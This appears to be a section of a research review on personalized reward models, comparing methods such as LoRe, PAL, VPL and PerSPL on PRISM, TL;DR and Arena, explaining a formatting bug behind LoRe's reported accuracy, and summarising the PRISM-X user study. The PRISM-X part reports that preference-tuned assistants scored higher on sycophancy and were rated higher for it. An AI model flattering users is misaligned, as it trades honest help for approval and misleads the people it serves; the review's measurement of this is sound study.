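For unseen PRISM raters, most of the improvement over the original Skywork model comes from training a pooled model on other participants' choices, which adds 4.7 points, rather than from adapting to individuals. Meta Reward Modeling adds another 0.7 points from the same starting point, or 1.0 if it starts from the newer version of Skywork-Reward. PAL and LoRe do worse than the pooled model on PRISM. Cai and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since both methods have to fit a person's weights from very few choices. With 50 choices per new rater on TL;DR, LoRe does slightly better than the pooled model, but PAL still doesn't.

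### When seen and unseen raters score the same

On PRISM, no method's accuracy differs by more than 0.6 points between seen and unseen raters. Newcomers therefore appear to lose almost nothing, but a method can also treat the two groups alike because it has learned little about anyone. For example, a pooled model, which doesn't distinguish between raters, could be right about 64% of the time for both groups.

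| Seen raters | Unseen raters | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | The method learns people's tastes and can work out a newcomer's from a few choices. |
| 70% | 64% | It learns the tastes of the people in its training data but can't adapt to others. |
| 64% | 64% | It learns hardly any personal taste, so there is nothing for newcomers to miss. |

The gap between the groups is zero in both the top and bottom rows, so only the comparison with the pooled model distinguishes the two rows. The PRISM results are much closer to the bottom row. Cai and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the older methods, though they argue that their own does learn from sparse data. The TL;DR results suggest the same. Each seen rater supplied two or three times as many choices as the 50 from each unseen rater, yet no method predicted seen raters' choices noticeably better than unseen raters'.

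### LoRe's 71%

Bose and colleagues reported much better results for LoRe on PRISM than Cai and colleagues did. In their tests on unseen raters, LoRe was right 71.0% of the time, compared with 61.0% for their pooled model, 59.0% for PAL and 58.2% for VPL. Cai and colleagues got 63.1% from LoRe, which was below their own pooled model.

Differences in the data are an unlikely cause. Both groups kept only participants with at least six conversations, split them in half at random 20 times, and used representations from Skywork-Reward. Bose and colleagues used validation data to choose the number of features, from 2 to 50, but it would be surprising if this tuning added eight points to a method that otherwise does worse than a pooled model.

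The best explanation so far is a formatting error in LoRe's released code, which Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) reported in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. The code stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, so the model saw rejected answers wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A model could pick the preferred answer by its punctuation without learning anything about taste, and the same clue in the test data raised its test accuracy. LoRe's accuracy was about 98% with the error and about 59% after Eldagla and colleagues corrected it, no better than Skywork-Reward without further training.

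They also found that the code had extracted the wrong part of Skywork-Reward. LoRe can pull its features towards the original model's scoring layer, which rates answers, but the released version pulled them towards an arbitrary internal column of numbers.

According to Eldagla and colleagues, the LoRe team indicated in private correspondence that the formatting error had affected its published accuracy. The 71.0% is therefore not reliable evidence for personalization, but exactly how it arose is still unknown. The error produced 98% in the rerun, not 71%, and it should also have helped the pooled model, which scored only 61.0%.

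### How well the pooled model is trained

The TL;DR results have a different problem. Three groups have compared the methods on unseen TL;DR raters, with 100 choices from each seen rater. The third group, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), also tested on Chatbot Arena data in *PerSPL*.

| Method | TL;DR, Bose and colleagues | TL;DR, Cai and colleagues | TL;DR, Xu and colleagues | Arena, Xu and colleagues |
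|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pooled model** | 60.0 | 67.8 | 64.3 | 78.1 |
| **VPL** | 62.1 | 67.7 | 56.9 | 61.9 |
| **PAL** | 64.9 | 65.9 | 56.4 | 58.4 |
| **GPO** | not tested | 68.0 | 64.6 | 77.7 |
| **LoRe** | 66.2 | 68.6 | 68.4 | 78.4 |
| **Meta Reward Modeling** | not tested | 69.6 | 69.8 | 77.2 |
| **PerSPL** | not tested | not tested | 70.1 | 81.0 |

LoRe's TL;DR accuracy varies by only 2.4 points between the groups, while the pooled model's varies by 7.8. LoRe's lead is 6.2 points in the first column, 0.8 in the second and 4.1 in the third, so its size depends mainly on how well each group trained the pooled model. The pooled model in the third column is a particularly weak baseline. Its accuracy varied widely over five runs, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and on average it did slightly worse than Skywork-Reward with no further training, which got 64.6%. VPL and PAL scored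 low in that column because Xu and colleagues ran them on the small, old language models that came with the two methods' original code.

In a cold start, PerSPL tries to get more out of a rater's few choices. Language models can write any number of unrated answers, and PerSPL predicts which of them the rater would like. Ordinary scores can't be compared between questions, so PerSPL adds a penalty that pulls the average score of each pair towards zero, which makes scores roughly comparable. It then fits a curve for each rater that converts scores into probabilities, keeps the answers with confident predictions, and trains on them as if the rater had judged them.

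On the Arena data, with 12 choices from each unseen rater, PerSPL beat the pooled model by 2.9 points and LoRe, which has the same kind of scoring layer, by 2.6. The 2.9-point gain is the largest over a reasonable pooled model in any of these comparisons. But each run had only 571 test choices, and PerSPL's score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across the five runs. On TL;DR, PerSPL beat Meta Reward Modeling by 0.3 points.

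### Removing the personal part

Comparing a personalized method with a separately trained pooled model always leaves room for doubt about which one the researchers tuned better. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this by building a model whose personal part they can switch off. It resembles LoRe but allows negative weights, and it divides each rater's weights in two:

w_h = w̄ + δ_h

Here w̄ is the same for all raters and δ_h is rater h's deviation from it. Setting every δ_h to zero turns the trained model into a pooled one with the same features and training.

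The test covered 200 raters from Community Alignment, who had supplied a median of 225 pairs each. The model was correct about 67% of the time, three percentage points more than Skywork-Reward alone. Removing the personal deviations changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The deviations didn't improve accuracy even for the 37 raters with at least 250 pairs, so the shortage of data in PRISM can't be the whole explanation.

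Eldagla and colleagues trained the features and w̄ on 140 people, then fitted only the deviation for each of the other 60, who served as the unseen raters. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Choices from the new rater | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared weights only** | 66.6 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| **After adapting to the rater** | 65.4 | 65.5 | 66.3 | 66.1 |

Adapting never helped on average. The differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so they don't show that it did harm either.

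Another test predicted each rater's choices with weights fitted to a different, randomly chosen rater. For artificial raters with strong tastes, a rater's own weights beat the other rater's by 40 points. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero.

To test whether the method was too weak to find personal taste, which could explain a result like this, Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial taste in the PRISM data. They gave half the raters a liking for some quality and the other half an equal dislike. With 15 pairs per rater, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so 15 pairs are enough to detect a strong preference that divides raters into two camps. The method could still have missed weaker or more complicated tastes.

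The features used to represent answers may also miss some differences in people's tastes. All of this work, like most of the comparisons above, used a frozen Skywork-Reward model trained on pooled preferences. In Barreto and colleagues' simulations, features from a pooled model were nearly useless for personalization, while a network trained with rater IDs throughout did much better. Nobody in these comparisons retrained a whole large network on real raters with their IDs, so a larger gain is still possible.

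### The worst-served raters

An average accuracy of 65% could mean that everyone gets about 65%, or that some people get 80% and others get far less. In Cai and colleagues' test, Meta Reward Modeling was right only 37.9% of the time for the tenth of unseen PRISM raters it predicted worst, but chance alone produces some low scores when each person has few test choices.

If the model were right 64.9% of the time, its measured average, for every rater, nobody would be badly served. But with ten test pairs per rater, it would still get only three or four right for some raters by chance, and ranking raters by their results would put those people at the bottom. The next table shows what chance alone would produce under the binomial distribution.

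| Group | Measured accuracy (%) | Chance alone, 10 test pairs each (%) | Chance alone, 15 test pairs each (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worst 10% of raters** | 37.9 | 37 | 43 |
| **Worst 20%** | 43.9 | 44 | 48 |
| **Worst 50%** | 53.2 | 53 | 55 |

If each rater has ten pairs, chance reproduces all three measured figures almost exactly. With 15 pairs, the median in Eldagla and colleagues' version of the PRISM test set, chance accounts for about 22 of the 27 points between the average rater and the worst tenth. The true effect is probably larger than 22 points, because some raters have fewer pairs than others and several pairs often come from one conversation, where one misunderstanding can spoil them all.

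So the 37.9% doesn't establish that a tenth of people have tastes opposite to the model's predictions, or that the model serves everyone equally well. A direct check would identify the worst tenth using half of each person's test choices, then measure the model's accuracy for them on the other half. If only chance put them there, that accuracy would return to about 65%.

TL;DR is much better suited to this question in that each rater has nearly 1,900 test choices, so the standard error for one person is only about one point. Cai and colleagues found that accuracy also drops for the TL;DR raters who are hardest to predict, and that drop must reflect real differences between raters. But the worst tenth of the 20 unseen raters is two people, and OpenAI had trained them to apply the same standard as everyone else.

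### Two benchmarks for personalization

If personal taste affects only a minority of pairs, testing on all pairs makes any gain look small. Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench to concentrate on the pairs where personalization should matter. They started from the Chatbot Arena and PRISM data and applied three filters:

- **Raters:** they kept people with at least five pairs.
- **Questions:** GPT-4o mini rated how much the best answer to each question could depend on the person, and they dropped questions with little potential.
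- **Pairs:** they kept pairs on which five judge models disagreed strongly with each other.

They also dropped PRISM pairs with nearly equal ratings. This left 723 PRISM participants and only 131 of the 13,383 users in the Arena data. The table gives accuracy in percent for the methods that use the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The margins of error are four to six points on the Arena data and one to two on PRISM.

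| Method | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge model, no personal information** | 53.7 | 52.8 |
| **Judge model with SynthesizeMe** | 61.6 | 55.2 |
| **GPO** | 56.7 | 56.5 |
| **VPL** | 54.9 | 58.2 |
| **PAL** | 56.7 | 54.2 |
| **Pooled reward model** | 68.3 | 64.3 |
| **Reward model with SynthesizeMe** | 69.7 | 62.7 |

Even on pairs selected to favor personalization, an ordinary pooled reward model beat GPO, VPL and PAL by a wide margin. The pooled model had an advantage because it trained on the full, unfiltered datasets, including the test raters' other choices without their names. Adding SynthesizeMe's personas and examples to a reward model made no clear difference. The highest scores in the study were 72.2% on the Arena data, from a 70-billion-parameter reward model with personas, and 64.3% on PRISM, from the pooled model in the table.

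PRISM's profiles also allowed a rare test of whether demographics help predict real choices between AI answers. Giving the judge model a rater's demographic details raised accuracy by 3.3 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama and by 1.3 points for the 8-billion one, but lowered it by half a point for the 70-billion one. The pattern suggests that demographics helped the small models in some general way rather than by revealing much about the individual rater.

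The third filter affects how to read these figures. Suppose nearly everyone agrees on 70 of 100 pairs, and any decent model gets 95% of those right. On the other 30, a general model is right 50% of the time and a personalized one 60%. Personalization then gains three points on the full set and ten on the filtered one. Both figures are correct, but the smaller one is what an average user would notice. The filter also puts judge models at a disadvantage because it selects pairs that are hard for such models to judge, which could explain part of the pooled reward model's lead over them. Judges can also disagree about a pair because the answers are equally good, in which case the rater's choice may be too close to random for any model to predict.

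The similarly named *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses generated answers instead of selected ones. Its 2,830 questions come from an existing collection that lists, for each question, the points the asker wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and another meant to avoid it. The asker never chose between the two. Five annotators scored every answer from 1 to 5. On the personal points, the answers that followed the list averaged about 4.9 and the others about 1.5, while both kinds scored above 4 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

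Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, with 72.4% on questions about arts and entertainment, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. Ma and colleagues present these results as evidence that reward models struggle with personalization, but none of the models had any information about the user. If the pairs differed only in personal taste, a model that knows nothing about the person should be right half the time, so the 22 to 26 points above guessing must come from something else. Ma and colleagues suggest that what individual users want overlaps with what people want in general. The annotators' scores support this, since they also rated the rejected answers 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness. Gemini 3 Flash may also have scored higher because it was judging its own writing.

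When the researchers added the user's earlier questions to the prompt, accuracy fell. It recovered, and often rose above the original level, after they trained a separate model to turn those questions into a list of what the user probably wants for the current one. This result is useful for a new rater who has a history of questions but no recorded choices. The benchmark could not be used to test how well VPL, PAL and similar methods adapt to a user, because it has only one question per user and therefore no choices for them to adapt to.

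Ma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's score on their benchmark predicts how well it selects personalized answers or trains a model to write them. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, higher than for PersonalRewardBench. With only six reward models compared, correlations of this size could easily be due to chance. The judge also used the lists of points from which the benchmark was built, which favors their benchmark.

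### PRISM-X

Accuracy on old choices doesn't tell a developer whether people will like a personalized assistant better. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues asked them. In September 2025, about two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned and compared four assistants without knowing which was which:

- **Base:** the 8-billion-parameter Llama with Meta's own general training.
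- **Pooled tuning:** the same Llama, trained further on all PRISM participants' choices together.
- **Personalized tuning:** the same, plus a learned list of numbers for each participant, which the model reads before the question.
- **Personalized prompting:** a Llama with 8 or 70 billion parameters and written instructions about the participant, either demographic facts alone or those facts with a summary of the person's earlier conversations and choices.

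Each participant held four conversations, one on any subject, one on their values, one on something controversial, and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each, they wrote an opening message, saw answers from four assistants, and picked a favorite. They then continued talking with all four for at least two minutes before rating and ranking them and stating how much they would pay for each per week.

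| Assistant | First choice (%) | Rating compared with base (out of 100) | Weekly price compared with base | Length of first answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Personalized tuning** | 31.8 | +5.8 | +$0.43 | 355 |
| **Pooled tuning** | 28.5 | +4.3 | +$0.33 | 355 |
| **Base** | 22.0 | 0 | 0 | 306 |
| **Personalized prompting** | 17.7 | −3.6 | −$0.22 | 262 |

When participants' first choice was one of the two tuned models, they chose the personalized one 53% of the time. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after Kirk and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The difference in ratings, about 1.5 points out of 100, was significant but small. Against the base model, the personalized model received 59% of the choices. In human tests, PReF and FSPO had win rates of 67% to 72%, but only against assistants without comparable preference training. *PRISM-X*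 shows that much of such an advantage can remain without personalization.

These participants were all in the training data, so the study measures how much personalization helps known people, not how much it helps in a cold start. A newcomer would get the generic list of numbers, which the study didn't test on anyone. If six conversations' worth of data helps known people so little, this method has little to offer someone who has supplied less. The result may not apply to other methods, though. Kirk and colleagues tested one method on a small model, and the pooled model could already infer some preferences from the questions.

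The tuned models wrote longer answers, which participants preferred. Each additional 100 characters in the first answer multiplied the odds of its being chosen by 1.57. At that rate, the tuned models' extra 49 characters would raise their odds by about 25%. The measured increases were 31% for pooled tuning and 46% for personalized tuning. When Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the advantage of pooled tuning shrank considerably, while personalized tuning stayed significantly ahead of the base model on all three main measures. Length also explains much of the poor result for prompting, which produced the shortest answers. Because the study used simple prompts and open models much weaker than today's best, that result isn't good evidence that instructions about the user harm current assistants.

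**Sycophancy.** Kirk and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to score the conversations on scales from 1 to 10. The tuned models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on acting like a friend, and 0.46 higher on specificity. Participants gave higher ratings for all three traits, even at equal length. Ratings were 4.9 points higher for each additional point of specificity and 2.3 points higher for each additional point of sycophancy. Multiplying these figures suggests that greater specificity added about two points to the tuned models' ratings and greater sycophancy about one. These are correlations, so the true effects could be different, but they mean that some of the measured gain comes from a trait that may not be good for people. A reward model that predicts people's choices more accurately will also reproduce their preference for sycophancy more accurately.

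The conversations about emotional wellbeing tested the models on a new type of question with known raters. The tuned models' advantage was not significantly different from their advantage on familiar questions. Since most of that advantage came from pooled preferences, the result mainly shows that what the models learned about raters in general carried over to the new subject. The advantage from learning individual raters' preferences was too small to begin with to tell whether it carried over too.

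Participants rated six ways of personalizing an assistant for usefulness, comfort and sense of control. Methods that ask people directly, such as by having them compare answers or state their wishes, averaged 74 out of 100. Methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 53. Chat history scored in the middle because people found it useful but felt they had less control. These ratings are encouraging for methods that begin with a short interview, although people who volunteer for two long studies about rating AI answers may mind such questions less than most people do.

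Passive signals were also poor evidence of what participants liked. The assistant they wrote to first, or wrote to most, matched the one they said they preferred only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four. Their stated preferences were much more durable. When shown their own descriptions from 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences.

### Simulated raters and real ones

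Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant, based on that person's demographics, self-description and stated wishes. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the four assistants after reading the person's actual conversations, and in the other after holding its own. The first row of the table is the self-consistency check described earlier.

| Who predicts the participant's ranking | Same top choice (%) | Average rank correlation |
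|---|---|---|
| **The participant's own ratings** | 68.8 | 0.57 |
| **GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations** | 40.1 | 0.22 |
| **GPT-4o, holding its own conversations** | 32.3 | 0.11 |
| **Guessing** | 25 | 0 |

The simulation did much better at the group level, where the four assistants' overall popularity with simulated and real participants correlated at 0.98 or more. This is less impressive than it sounds, because there were only four assistants and two large differences in quality account for most of the correlation. The version given the real conversations wrongly ranked pooled tuning above personalized tuning, which is the comparison that matters for personalization.

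Some of the individual errors came from a bias toward assistants listed earlier. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first assistant listed as best 45% of the time and the last as best 7% of the time. Real participants ranked the assistant in each of the four positions as best between 23% and 29% of the time. Randomizing the order cancels this bias in a group average, but not in a prediction about one person.

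The simulated participants also favored well-worn debates such as universal basic income, while real people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. The simulated participants resembled each other far more than real people did, especially when talking about emotional wellbeing. They were also more sycophantic toward the assistants, scoring 3.4 out of 10 for sycophancy, compared with 1.2 for real participants.

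For research on new raters, the lack of variety is the most serious of these problems. PReF and FSPO used language models playing personas to learn how people differ from one another. If those personas differ in fewer or more predictable ways than people do, a method can tell them apart very well and still predict little about a real new rater. Kirk and colleagues tested a basic form of role-play with a 2024 model, and researchers have since trained models specifically to imitate people, so better simulations are likely. They would need to pass the same test on individuals as well as on averages.

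PersonalLLM simulates raters with weighted sums of reward models instead of role-play, so these biases don't apply to them. But its raters also make personalization look easier than it is. In Xu and colleagues' rerun, LoRe beat the pooled model by 5.0 points for unseen raters from PersonalLLM's nearly uniform population, where tastes differ least. With the same code, the gain for real Arena users was 0.3 points.
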